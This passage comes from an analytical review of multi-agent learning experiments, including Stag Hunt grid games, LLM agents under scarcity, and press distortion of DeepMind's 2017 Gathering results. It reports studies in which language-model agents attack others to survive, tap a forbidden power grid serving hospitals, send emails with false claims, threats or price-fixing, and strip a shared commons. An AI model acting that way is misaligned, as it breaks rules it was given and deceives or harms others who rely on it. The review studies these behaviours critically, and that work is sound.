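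|---|---|---|
| Both fixed | Some joint hunting | Foraging |
| Agents random, stag fixed | Some joint hunting | Foraging |
| Agents fixed, stag random | Some joint hunting | Some joint hunting |
| Both random | Some joint hunting | Foraging |

Agents settled on foraging in three of the four variants with a randomly moving stag. In the other five variants, they earned more than they would have from foraging but never consistently reached 50, and they earned less as the game became more random.

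Yasir and colleagues attribute the three failures to the uncertainty from the stag's random movement. This does not explain why agents hunted in the fourth variant, where both the stag's movement and its starting position were random, but failed when only its movement was random.

### The risk was small

Earlier work had linked agents' failure to hunt with a heavy penalty for hunting alone. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) proves that a standard learning method is very unlikely to find the stag outcome when that penalty is large. In this game the penalty is only 1 point, while a successful hunt can earn 23 points more than foraging.

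If an agent's partner hunts with probability p, hunting gives an average reward of 25p − (1 − p) and foraging gives 2, so hunting is better when p is above 3/26, or about 12 percent. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, use this threshold to explain which strategy agents learn. If both agents' starting estimates of p are above it, they encourage each other to hunt, and if both are below it, they move towards foraging. If each starting estimate were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, both would be above the threshold 78 percent of the time and both below it about 1 percent.

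Yasir and colleagues call joint foraging the "risk-dominant" outcome, but by the usual definition, joint hunting is risk-dominant. The risk-dominant outcome is the one a player would lose more by abandoning alone. An agent loses 23 points if it leaves a joint hunt to forage, but only 3 if it leaves joint foraging to hunt.

Foraging does pass this test in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021), where a joint hunt gives a reward of 2, foraging gives 1, and hunting alone gives −2 in the mildest version. An agent in that game should hunt only if its partner hunts more than 75 percent of the time. In the grid game, the payoffs alone suggest that agents should hunt, so the risk is a poor explanation for their failure to do so.

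### Joint hunts are hard to find by accident

A better explanation is that the agents rarely experienced a joint hunt. Suppose that early in training, the stag and both agents are equally likely to be on any of the 25 squares. When one agent lands on the stag, its partner is there too only 4 percent of the time. The average reward for stepping on the stag is then 0.04 × 25 − 0.96 × 1 = 0.04 points, compared with 2 for foraging. The agents could learn to avoid the stag before they learned to hunt it together.

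Peysakhovich and Lerer saw something similar in their own grid game. When they made the stag run away, agents never learned to hunt, because they were unlikely to step on it at the same time while exploring. In their standard version, the stag moves towards the nearest agent.

*AllenAct* (2020) reproduced that standard version with a stag covering four squares instead of one. Agents learned to hunt when the penalty for hunting alone was 0.5, 1 or 2, but foraged when it was 3. The original game gave a reward of 5 for a joint hunt and 1 for a plant, so with a penalty of 2 the threshold for a single encounter is 43 percent. The agents learned to hunt at that threshold, whereas Yasir and colleagues' agents failed to at 12 percent. The larger target may have helped, although the two experiments also used different networks and episode rules.

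Nesterov-Rappoport's version also has a stag that approaches the nearest agent. If Yasir and colleagues kept this rule for their predictable stag, random movement both made the stag harder to predict and stopped it from approaching the agents. A stag that walks a fixed circuit would separate the two effects, because agents could predict its path but would still have to go to it.

### Longer training and a head start

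The researchers checked whether the agents needed more time or better training settings. For each of the three failing variants, they searched for better settings and then trained for 12,000 iterations (48 million time steps) instead of 1,000. The agents still foraged, so the problem probably wasn't just a slightly slow start. But the search chose the settings that earned the most reward in the first 1,000 iterations. If agents were still foraging by then under every candidate setting, small differences in reward would be a poor guide to which settings might eventually lead them to hunt.

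They also trained a single policy to control both agents. It failed in the same three variants, even though it had no independent partner that could defect, so fear of a defecting partner, in the payoff sense, cannot fully explain the failures. In the other five variants, the controller's results differed widely between runs even when nothing in the environment was random, so chance events early in training probably had a large effect.

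In the most informative test, Yasir and colleagues first trained the agents for 500 iterations with no reward for foraging and a penalty of half a point per time step. The agents then trained for another 500 iterations under the original rules. They learned to hunt, and in the second stage their rewards settled well above what foraging alone could yield.

Removing the foraging reward lowers the threshold from 3/26 to 1/26, or 3.8 percent. In the example with random positions, the partner is on the stag 4 percent of the time, so stepping on it becomes barely worthwhile even before either agent has learned anything. The penalty for each time step also discourages agents from staying away. The real probabilities depend on how the agents and the stag move, but the example shows how a temporary change in rewards could lead agents to start hunting.

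The head start also shows that the networks could represent a hunting policy and keep it under the original rules. Leibo and colleagues did not run a similar test on the small networks in Gathering and Wolfpack.

### The payoff tables

Yasir and colleagues used the 2017 method to compute induced games for the three failing variants, averaging over 5,000 episodes. Agents given the head start served as cooperators, and agents that had learned to forage served as defectors. Both groups finished training in the variant being tested, which avoids much of the problem with the Gathering tables, whose policies came from opposite ends of the sweep.

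The table gives player 1's payoffs. The last column shows how likely the partner must be to cooperate before cooperating becomes the better choice.

| What is random | R | P | S | T | Greed | Fear | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag's movement | 15.29 | 1.98 | 0.49 | 2.02 | −13.27 | 1.49 | 10% |
| Stag's movement, agents' start | 10.76 | 1.93 | 0.45 | 1.95 | −8.81 | 1.48 | 14% |
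| All three settings | 8.38 | 1.95 | 0.42 | 1.96 | −6.42 | 1.53 | 19% |

All three are Stag Hunts, with negative greed and positive fear. But R is far below the 25 points for a joint hunt, because even two cooperators often failed to hunt together. In the middle row, an average of 10.76 means that they hunted jointly in about 38 percent of episodes if both foraged in the rest. If each agent instead paid the penalty for a lone hunt in the remaining episodes, the figure would be 45 percent.

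The sucker payoff also suggests that the cooperators did not always hunt. A cooperator that always hunted alone when paired with a forager would get −1, but these averaged about 0.5. They may have foraged when the stag was far away, or given up on it when their partner went for a plant. "Cooperator" here describes how an agent was trained and what it generally tends to do. Better hunters could produce a table with a much higher R.

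When only the stag's movement was random, player 2's payoffs narrowly failed Peysakhovich and Lerer's definition of a Stag Hunt, which requires T to be at least as large as P. Player 2 got T = 1.88 for foraging while its partner hunted, but P = 1.99 when both foraged. Yasir and colleagues nevertheless report that all their tables meet the definition. The gap of 0.11 is probably too large to be chance variation between episodes, because there were 5,000 episodes and foraging rewards barely vary. It may come from the particular policies that the researchers sampled. The gap does not change the signs of greed and fear, which are −13.38 and 1.75 for player 2.

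### Did the same matrix lead to different behaviour?

Yasir and colleagues conclude that variants of the game can map to the same matrix game and still lead agents to very different strategies. Their evidence is incomplete because they computed no payoff tables for the five variants in which agents learned to hunt. For those five, their only evidence is that all eight variants have the same reward rules.

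The same reward rules may induce different games. If the stag is predictable, a skilled hunter might wait beside it until its partner arrives, and go for a plant if the partner forages instead. Such a hunter would lose little or nothing when its partner defected, so S would be close to 2, fear would be close to zero, and the game might not be a social dilemma. The successful variants could therefore differ from the failing ones in their matrices as well as in what agents learned.

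In the *SocialJax* benchmark, Guo and colleagues list Coop Mining and Gift Refinement as Stag Hunts and the commons game as a tragedy of the commons. But the payoffs they measured for the commons game, described earlier, also form a Stag Hunt.

Researchers could fill the gap by training foragers in the five successful variants and matching them against the hunters. They could train the foragers by temporarily removing the reward for hunting, for example. No later study appears to have done this.

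The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that the payoff table alone does not determine what agents learn. Within each of the three failing variants, agents trained from scratch foraged and agents with a head start hunted, although the final rules and payoff table were the same for both. A Stag Hunt has two stable outcomes, and which one agents reach depends on where they start and what they happen to experience during training.

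### Noise from partners and from the world

*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) examines a related source of uncertainty, a partner that is still exploring, in a repeated Stag Hunt with no grid. A learner can mistake its partner's random actions for a lasting change of policy. Once the learner's probability of hunting falls below the threshold, the same quantity as the 3/26 calculated above, it settles on the safe choice and does not return to hunting.

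Making agents averse to variable rewards reduced cooperation, because hunting has the more variable reward. Having agents make smaller updates when their partner was hard to predict kept cooperation near 100 percent under severe noise. This might help agents on the grid keep hunting after a head start. It would do less for agents trained from scratch, which first need enough joint hunts to learn from.

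Risk aversion can still help in other ways. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) presents a learning method for agents that are averse to risk and do not always choose the best action. In coordination games, the researchers compared it with methods that look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. When paired with their training partners, the risk-averse agents performed competitively with those trained with the Nash methods, and they were much more robust with unfamiliar partners.

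Noise does not always prevent cooperation. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) describes a game in which each agent can give up some reward to benefit its partner, and the benefit is larger when the environment is in a productive state. Any defection degrades the environment for the next step, and mutual cooperation restores it. After one accidental defection, agents that cooperate only in the productive state both keep defecting in the degraded state. Agents that cooperate in both states recover at the next step, and learners that started from defection consistently ended up with this policy. These agents could cooperate at any step, whereas the hunters on the grid first had to reach a moving target together.

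## Language-model agents under scarcity

The agents in Gathering, Wolfpack and the commons game started with random networks and learned everything from rewards in the game. A language model has already been trained on large amounts of text and many other tasks before it plays. Researchers describe the game in a prompt, the model replies with an action, and the next prompt describes the result. Scarcity affects the model only through these descriptions and the simulation that produces them.

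The agents in the scarce and plentiful versions of Gathering behaved differently because they had learned different things. If researchers put one language model in a scarce simulation and then in a plentiful one, its network is the same in both, so a change in behaviour shows how a fixed model responds to scarcity rather than what a model learns from it. The response may draw on anything in the model's earlier training, from survival stories to articles about Gathering itself.

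Wording also affects how language-model agents behave. The networks in Gathering received coloured squares as input, while a language model may receive text saying that it will "die" or can "kill" another agent. Researchers who vary only the scarcity can't tell how much of the behaviour depends on such words.

### Two agents with nothing to eat

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a grid where moving uses 2 units of energy and standing still uses 1. They told the agents in the prompt that an agent dies if its energy drops below zero, and that agents can share energy or kill each other and take the victim's energy. They gave the agents no goal, not even survival. In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere.

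The researchers tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, which are now several generations old. They ran the test with the default prompt and again after adding one sentence: "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Trials with an attack, default prompt | Trials with an attack, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
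| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3 percent of trials with the default prompt and in all trials with the game prompt. In many trials, the agents searched for food together until both died.

Masumori and Ikegami do not state the number of trials, but it was almost certainly six for each model and prompt. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the averages are also consistent with six trials. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 shared an average of 0.333 times per trial with a standard deviation of 0.816, which fits two acts of sharing in one trial and none in the other five.

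GPT-4o therefore attacked in five of six trials with one prompt and in one of six with the other. If the extra sentence had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 8 percent of the time, and testing eight models gave it eight chances to appear. The zero attack rates are also uncertain, because a model that attacks 39 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of making no attacks in six trials.

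Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks reflect a genuine survival instinct, because they became rarer when the model was told it was playing a game. The drop shows that the added sentence changed the behaviour, but not which of the two prompts brought out the model's real tendency, if it has one. The Gemini models did not follow a common pattern, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash the paper's text describes the reverse of what its table shows.

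Another experiment in the same paper gives further evidence against explaining the agents' behavior by a single survival instinct. The prompt told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone that it described as deadly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had attacked in half of its earlier trials, followed the instruction every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had never attacked, followed it in only a third of trials.

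The payoffs in the two-agent test were also unlike those of a social dilemma. Suppose that both agents stand still and that attacking does not itself shorten the attacker's life. If neither attacks, each lives about 20 steps. If one kills the other at once, the killer lives about 40 steps and the victim none. T + S therefore equals 2R, as in the toy model of Gathering when a lone agent can collect every apple. Killing transfers survival time without reducing the total, and the killer also dies eventually because no food arrives.

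The two-agent test had no version with plentiful food, so it did not show how the agents' behavior changes with scarcity. In a separate simulation with up to 60 agents and regrowing food, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked other agents. That simulation differed from the two-agent test in too many ways to substitute for a version with plentiful food.

### One model at several levels of shortage

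*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) varied the supply of power. Four copies of one model had to survive for 13 turns, each using one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden power grid, which the prompt said supplied hospitals and homes. In the scarce version, all four could survive if each took 2.5 units from the battery. In the other two versions, they started with enough power to last until the end.

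The effect of scarcity depended heavily on the model. Nearly half of the eleven models used the forbidden grid substantially more when supply was scarce, while Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly used it at any level of supply. Some other models used it often even when they had no need to, with up to 36 violations in a single simulation, so scarcity was not the only reason agents broke the rule.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and varied both scarcity and wording. Five agents share a fishery, and each needs 7 fish per round. The fish they leave in the lake double, up to its capacity, so a full lake can supply half its capacity every round.

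| Version | Final capacity | Sustainable catch per round | Needed by five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 | 50 | 35 |
| Duress | 65 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Fatal scarcity | 56 | 28 | 35 |

Under duress, the agents can cover the final shortfall with fish saved from the earlier, richer rounds. Under fatal scarcity, the lake can support exactly four agents. The agents can write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, including laws that remove a member.

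To separate the influences on these votes, Rehm had the models vote on the same law, which removed a named agent, under different conditions. When the law named the voter, greater scarcity made the models more willing to approve it, with approval rising from 4 percent under abundance to 8 percent under duress and 34 percent under fatal scarcity.

Adding one note to the prompt could change this result almost completely. Under fatal scarcity, a note about duty to the community raised approval of the voter's own removal from 34 to 91 percent, while a note about acting in one's own interest cut it to 2.5 percent. Each figure comes from 80 planned votes across eight models, so these figures are much more reliable than the GPT-4o comparison. Under abundance, where removing someone saves nobody, the same notes made little difference. The effect of the wording depended on scarcity, and a sweep with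 only one prompt would have missed most of this effect.

The form of the ballot also affected how the models voted. In a second test, with a different law, they approved a removal 8 percent of the time when a preview named the victim, and 55 percent of the time when the same law would remove someone only in a later round. Most voters still mentioned the removal when they explained their votes, so they had not simply overlooked it.

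Changing the supply also worked. When the community under fatal scarcity started with a reserve of 100 units, the agents almost stopped proposing removals. The share of runs that lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving rose from 2.5 to 27.5 percent, mostly because the agents shared out the reserve.

### The newest models in an apple commons

Most groups of language models had already failed to preserve the resource in GovSim, the original version of this fishery, according to a summary in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026).

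In October 2026, Guo and colleagues reported a similar failure with much newer models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They had teams of five copies of one model play the extended harvesting game described earlier. Each team played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map. The researchers told the agents in the prompt that a patch eaten bare would produce nothing more, so the agents did not have to learn this by ruining one.

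Every team still stripped the orchard before the end of every trial. Claude Opus 5.5 made its apples last much longer than the other models did and earned an average of 13.5 points per agent, compared with their 8.3 to 10.2. But its orchard lasted longest in the second trial and ran out sooner in later ones.

The agents' notes may explain this. The network stays fixed during the game, but each agent writes down lessons and reads them in the next trial. From the third trial on, nearly all the Claude agents concluded that restraint would not benefit them because others would take the apples anyway. They had learned this by playing with copies of themselves, so experience of depletion changed their behaviour through written notes instead of training.

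Such changes are hard to interpret when every player is a copy of the same model, because an agent that adapts to its situation can then produce the same pattern as one that follows a fixed rule. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) points out this problem, and its remedy is to have a model play with scripted partners or a different model.

Guo and colleagues also ran mixed teams of one Claude Opus 5.5 agent and four other models. Claude's return fell to the others' level, and the orchard disappeared as quickly as it did with teams of the weaker models. Claude still waited for apples to reach their most valuable stage, but it stopped leaving them to regrow, so its restraint in the first setting depended partly on its partners.

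The agents could also zap each other. A hit sent the target back to a starting point and froze it for 12 steps, but did not directly change anyone's points. In one published example, a GPT-6 Sol agent had been hit three times by step 40 of its first trial. After a trial in a mixed team, Claude wrote that zapping the agent that stripped the most patches "once or twice did not stop it".

Guo and colleagues showed that current models can exhaust a commons whose rules they have read. The researchers did not compare different levels of supply or report how often each model zapped, so their experiment does not show whether scarcer apples would make the models attack more, as happened with the trained agents in Gathering.

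### How much capacity there is for each agent

Scarcity can also cause trouble when agents cannot attack. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents that repeatedly decide whether to use a shared resource, such as a charging station. The resource has room for between one and six of them, and it overloads if more try to use it than it has room for.

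The agents used small, old language models with 124 million to 410 million parameters. A model saw a list of how many agents had tried to use the resource in recent rounds and predicted the next number. Ordinary code then turned this prediction into a decision:

1. The code adds up the probabilities that the model gives to every number within the capacity. The sum, q, is the forecast chance that there will be room.
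2. Each agent has a disposition p between 0 and 1, which sets how far it follows the forecast.
3. The agent tries to use the resource with probability p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q).

An agent with p = 1 follows the forecast, and one with p = 0 does the opposite. The more sophisticated versions also adjust p based on past results, and the most sophisticated one sorts agents with similar p into groups that influence their members. Johnson wrote the rules for both processes by hand, so the language models did not invent the groups, and their weights never changed.

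The results depended on the ratio of capacity to the number of agents. Below about 0.5, the simplest agents caused the fewest overloads. Above that, the versions with different models and adjustable dispositions did best, with almost no overloads when capacity was plentiful. For seven agents, the change comes between capacities of three and four.

Johnson explains this by group size. Seven agents typically split into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own, and members of a group tend to act together. If the capacity is two, a single group overloads the resource, but if it is four, a group and the remaining agent both fit.

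When capacity was scarce, adaptation with grouping still worked better than adaptation without it, because grouping prevented even larger crowds from forming. In a test with 15 agents, grouping reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points at a ratio of 0.40 but increased them by 8.9 points at 0.67.

The simplest agents, however, had the advantage of not having to discover how scarce the resource was. Each tried to use it at random, with a probability equal to the ratio of capacity to population. Calculation shows that seven such agents overload a capacity of one in 26 percent of rounds, a capacity of two in 32 percent and a capacity of five in 36 percent. The most sophisticated version overloaded a capacity of one in 91.5 percent of rounds.

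The scoring rule also gave agents that adapt to their scores little reason to prevent overloads. An agent gained a point if it used the resource when there was room or stayed away when there was an overload, and otherwise it lost a point. With a capacity of one, if one agent used the resource, the group scored −5 in total, because the six agents that stayed away each lost a point. If two agents used it, the resource was overloaded but the group scored +3.

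This also changes the meaning of Johnson's finding that some agents did very well while the system failed. With a capacity of one, agents that tended to follow the forecast won 84 percent of rounds in the most sophisticated version. Since the resource had room in only 8.5 percent of rounds, they must have won mostly by staying away from it.

The crossover near 0.5 has therefore been shown only for these hand-written rules and this scoring system. Johnson does report that, in separate work by Mori and colleagues, larger commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, coordinated worse in the same game. A useful next test would be to give capable models the capacity, penalise every agent for an overload, and see whether the crossover remains.

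### Shortages in simulated economies

Two other studies from 2026 placed language models in small economies, where shortages had less dramatic effects. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five agents earn energy by answering exam questions, which the simulation offers as jobs. Every word they generate uses energy, and larger models use more. An agent that runs out becomes inactive unless another agent donates energy.

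The researchers cut the number of jobs per round from 12 to 6, and tested this separately with agents told to maximise their own energy and agents told to maximise the group's. The table shows how many of the 30 rounds each agent stayed active, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Own energy, 12 jobs | Own energy, 6 jobs | Group energy, 12 jobs | Group energy, 6 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
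| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 28.8 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 9.2 | 19.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 7.2 | 10.4 | 9.8 |

The three smaller models lost nothing, and two of them earned more energy per unit spent when they worked for the group. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a shorter list of jobs made choosing easier. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, spent 42 units of energy per round on its decisions instead of 74. The changes for the two larger models are uncertain because there were only five runs.

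Another reason for the mild effect is that six jobs were still enough for five agents, since each could attempt only one per round. Well-paid jobs did become scarcer, as the number of hard jobs fell from four to two. Agents picked the same job more often and had to split the reward if more than one succeeded. Cutting the supply to three jobs would test a real shortage.

Hansen and colleagues also let the agents spend a little energy to sabotage a job so that nobody earned anything from it. Only one agent did this, four times. But this experiment went back to 12 jobs per round, and sabotage brought the saboteur no energy. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the agents would attack when jobs are scarce and an attack is profitable.

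In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) looked for dishonesty instead of violence. They analysed 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. A language-model judge, helped by automatic checks against the simulation's records, classified 12.6 percent as misaligned. About two thirds of these contained false factual claims, and the rest involved manipulation, price-fixing or threats.

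When an agent's stock was in the lowest quarter for its run, the odds that its email was misaligned were 1.58 times as high. If 12.5 percent of emails are misaligned when stock is adequate, about 18 percent would be misaligned when it is low.

| Who classified the emails | Odds ratio for low stock | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main judge | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.36 | 0.94 to 1.97 |
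| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.31 | 0.90 to 1.92 |
| All three judges agree | 1.10 | 0.71 to 1.70 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no link, and every interval except the first includes 1. Li and colleagues also found no link with falling revenue, although that estimate was very imprecise. Receiving a misaligned email from the same partner had a slightly stronger association, with an odds ratio of 1.65.

The researchers did not assign low stock at random, so it may not be the cause of the false statements. An agent that loses track of its orders could both run out of goods and make false statements about them. Comparing each agent with itself over time still gives an odds ratio of 1.51, which makes lasting differences between agents a less likely explanation. But an agent may write more about payments and deliveries when its shelves are empty, and so have more chances to get a fact wrong. Giving randomly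 chosen agents an unexpected delivery would help separate these possibilities.

The false claims may not have been lies. The main judge could examine a summary of the agent's reasoning for 131 of the emails with false claims, and it found no explicit intention to deceive in any of them. Such summaries can leave out intentions, so this does not rule out deliberate deception.

### Programs that play Gathering

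In the ten-player Gathering experiment described earlier, Gallego had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write the players' programs. The published code shows how the peaceful programs, written after feedback that included social measures, differed from the combative ones, written after feedback on reward alone.

The peaceful program assigns each square to the territory of the player that can reach it in the fewest steps, taking walls into account. The territories change as the players move. A player goes to the nearest apple in its territory. If there is none, it waits where one will reappear.

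The program with combat divides the map into ten fixed vertical strips instead. Before collecting apples, a player checks whether it can shoot someone straight ahead, then whether it could after turning. It also chases wounded players within 8 squares and fires at anyone very close. A player one hit from removal runs from nearby threats.

All ten players run the same program, so an attacker never meets a peaceful player running a different program. Only the mutual cooperation and mutual defection outcomes in the payoff table can occur, so greed and fear cannot explain the combat routines.

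Those routines may have reduced the harvest very little. The map has about 120 places where apples grow, and each apple returns after 25 steps, so the players together can collect at most about 4.8 apples per step. Gemini's programs collected 4.59 apples per step with the social measures and 4.58 without them, while Claude's collected 3.53 and 3.47. Any combat in Gemini's programs must have been too rare to reduce the harvest much, so the reward gave the model little incentive to remove it.

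The code excerpts come from representative runs, and Gallego made only three runs for each model and type of feedback. He does not report how many programs contained combat routines or how often those routines were executed. The two excerpts differ clearly, but they are weaker evidence of how often each type of feedback leads to fighting.

Wording may also have contributed here. In both conditions, the prompt included the name Gathering, the word "rivals" for the other players, and ready-made functions for aiming the beam and for an "exploitative action". The social feedback also defined peace as the absence of "aggressive beaming". Gallego presented the measures as information, not as goals, but the model still received a definition that described firing at others as aggression. Giving a model the same numbers under neutral names would show whether it responded to the numbers or to the wording.

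Gallego kept the apple respawn time at 25 steps, so the experiment does not show how scarcity affects the programs. To compare them with the trained agents of 2017, researchers could ask models to write a separate program for each player, reward each program only for its own apples, and repeat this at several respawn times.

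## The "AI turns aggressive" headlines and what the sweeps show about dispositions

In February 2017, many news reports used Gathering to suggest that AI turns on its rivals under pressure, and does so more readily as it becomes smarter. These are claims about dispositions, tendencies that an agent carries from one situation to another. The 2017 sweeps measured only how agents behaved in the settings where they had trained.

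### From the blog post to the headlines

The blog post by Leibo and colleagues is dated 2 February 2017, and news reports appeared by 9 February. Some of the first were accurate. SiliconANGLE's *DeepMind's AIs can fight or cooperate* (2017) explained that more complex agents tagged more in Gathering but cooperated more in Wolfpack. Bloomberg's story, which TechCentral republished as *When our robot overlords arrive, will they decide to kill us*, also gave the researchers' explanation that the harder skill is aiming in Gathering and cooperating in Wolfpack. Leibo told Bloomberg that whether agents learn to cooperate or compete depends strongly on their environment.

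The headlines were often more alarming than the articles. IoT World Today ran the same Bloomberg story under the headline *Google DeepMind Researches Why Robots Kill or Cooperate*. Gizmodo's *Google Test Of AI's Killer Instinct Shows We Should Be Very Careful* gave a fairly calm account of both games. HotHardware's headline, *Google DeepMind Grooms Skynet Uprising By Teaching AI To Become Aggressive*, referred to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

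Leibo and colleagues used the phrase "highly aggressive" for the policies that agents learned where apples were scarce or a tagged player stayed out of the game for a long time. The press then used it to describe Google's AI. On 13 February, ScienceAlert published Crew's (2017) *Google's New AI Has Learned to Become "Highly Aggressive" in Stressful Situations*. HuffPost UK's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* offered readers an insight into the "psychology" of selfish machines.

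A later version of the ScienceAlert article also treats "DeepMind" as a single AI system that beat the world's best Go players, learned to mimic a human voice, and was then tested on its willingness to cooperate. DeepMind is a company, and the agents in Gathering were small networks that started from random values and had never played Go. Readers who think one system did all these things may naturally conclude that the apple game revealed its character.

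Several reports also quoted Leibo telling Wired that the model shows some human-like behaviour arising from learning and from the agents' surroundings. ScienceAlert and HuffPost UK added two more sentences, including one about the "greed motivation", as if they came from the same interview. Both appear word for word in the paper, though Leibo may have repeated them to Wired. In the paper, greed is a difference between two payoffs, but when the sentence about it is presented as an interview quote, it sounds like an explanation of what the agents wanted.

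The story became less accurate as it spread. In March 2017, Nature World News (2017) retold it from ScienceAlert, Gizmodo and Wired. In October 2018, an opinion column in The Washington Times (2018) claimed that the systems would "shoot to injure, stop or even kill". In the game, a tagged player is unharmed and returns after a set number of frames.

### Attacking when it feels it is losing

ScienceAlert says that DeepMind turns to highly aggressive strategies when it "feels like it's about to lose". IBTimes UK's *Google's DeepMind tests AI vs AI* says that the AI may become aggressive if it feels it may lose out. The blog post *News distortion example* (Jed, 2017) quotes the Daily Express as saying that DeepMind turns aggressive when it is "in fear of losing".

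The agents had no information about whether they were losing. Their input was an image of the squares around them, and the paper's description of it doesn't mention either player's score. Leibo told Bloomberg that the agents had no short-term memory, so they couldn't track the score either. Apart from random exploration, a trained agent with a given view acts the same way whether it is 50 apples ahead or 50 behind.

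Gathering also has no winner or loser. An agent's reward depends only on its own apples, so collecting 40 earns the same reward whether its rival collects 20 or 60. Even IFLScience, which later criticised the claim that agents turned aggressive when losing, mistakenly wrote that each agent was meant to gather more than the other.

Agents rewarded for collecting more apples than their partner would probably have behaved differently. In the toy model of Gathering with 2 apples per step, attacking a peaceful partner reduces an agent's own apples from 1 per step to 0.83 and its partner's from 1 to 0.17. An agent rewarded only for its own apples therefore has no reason to attack. If the reward were the size of the lead, attacking would raise it from 0 to 0.67 per step, so attacking would be worthwhile even when apples were plentiful. The real agents did not learn to attack in the most plentiful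 settings, which fits agents that learn only from their own apples.

The paper's vocabulary may have encouraged the claim. Leibo and colleagues use "fear" to mean the payoff difference P − S, which they explain as the danger of being taken out by a rival. IBTimes UK quoted this explanation, and a reader who didn't know the technical definition could easily picture a frightened agent.

Researchers could test the claim by showing agents both scores during training, then comparing how often the agents fire from the same position when ahead and when behind.

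### Turning on others as the apples run out

DeepMind's own wording invited this reading. In the blog post quoted earlier, Leibo and colleagues wrote that agents learn to tag each other "as the number of apples is reduced", which sounds like one pair of agents reacting to a shrinking supply. The only hint that the change happens during training is the word "learn".

The sweep compared separately trained agents, and the researchers did not gradually cut the supply during any match. Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* described the sweep as a single match in which the pair started peacefully and became more aggressive "as the fruit pile dwindled". HotHardware and ScienceAlert gave similar accounts.

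Bloomberg's version was better because it explained that the researchers could vary how often apples appeared, and that the agents learned to attack when apples were scarce.

Something like the press's version could still be true within an episode. If every apple is on the map at the start and the agents collect them faster than they return, fewer apples would be visible after a while, and an agent might then fire more. Its policy could produce this pattern without any memory, because the agent can see how many apples are nearby. Leibo and colleagues report an overall beam-use rate for each setting, so their results neither support nor rule out such a change. Recording how many apples were in view at each shot would show whether agents fire more when they see fewer apples.

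The commons game is closer to what the headlines describe, because the same learners made apples scarce and then began to tag each other more. But this happened over thousands of training episodes, and they kept tagging after the apples recovered.

### Smarter and more aggressive

In the *Fortune* article *Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate*, Morris (2017) drew the broadest conclusion. He reported that more capable agents tagged more often no matter how scarce the apples were, and inferred that smart robots have "no inherent hesitation to harm one another", or presumably any human in their way.

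Morris was right that the game gives an agent no reason to hesitate, apart from the time it takes to fire. But this is equally true of agents with small networks, so it can't explain why those with larger networks tagged more. The agents also couldn't learn anything about harming people, because the only other player was a coloured square that disappeared for a while.

According to ScienceAlert, aggression appeared only when the team tested "more and more complex forms of DeepMind". Leibo and colleagues compared just two network sizes, which is too few to show a steady trend. The agents in the main Gathering sweep presumably had the small default network, so even the policies Leibo and colleagues call highly aggressive probably did not need a large network.

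The main evidence against the general claim comes from Wolfpack, where larger networks led to more joint hunting. Most reports mentioned Wolfpack, but some left out this result.

| Report | Links attacks to losing | Mentions Wolfpack | Says larger networks cooperated more there |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiliconANGLE | No | Yes | Yes |
| TechCentral (Bloomberg) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gizmodo | No | Yes | Yes |
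| Morris | No | Yes | Yes |
| Engadget | No | Yes | Yes |
| IFLScience | Disputes it | Yes | Yes |
| IBTimes UK | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ScienceAlert | Yes | Yes | No |
| HuffPost UK | No | Yes | No |
| Daily Express, as described by Jed | Yes | No | No |
| The Washington Times | No | No | No |

ScienceAlert and HuffPost UK both described Wolfpack as a game that encourages cooperation. But they reported the effect of network size only for Gathering, so nothing in their articles contradicted the idea that smarter agents are more aggressive. *Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma* (2017), a post by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University research blog, sensibly pointed out that everything depends on the game, but it swapped the results for the two games.

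### The steps from a sweep to a disposition

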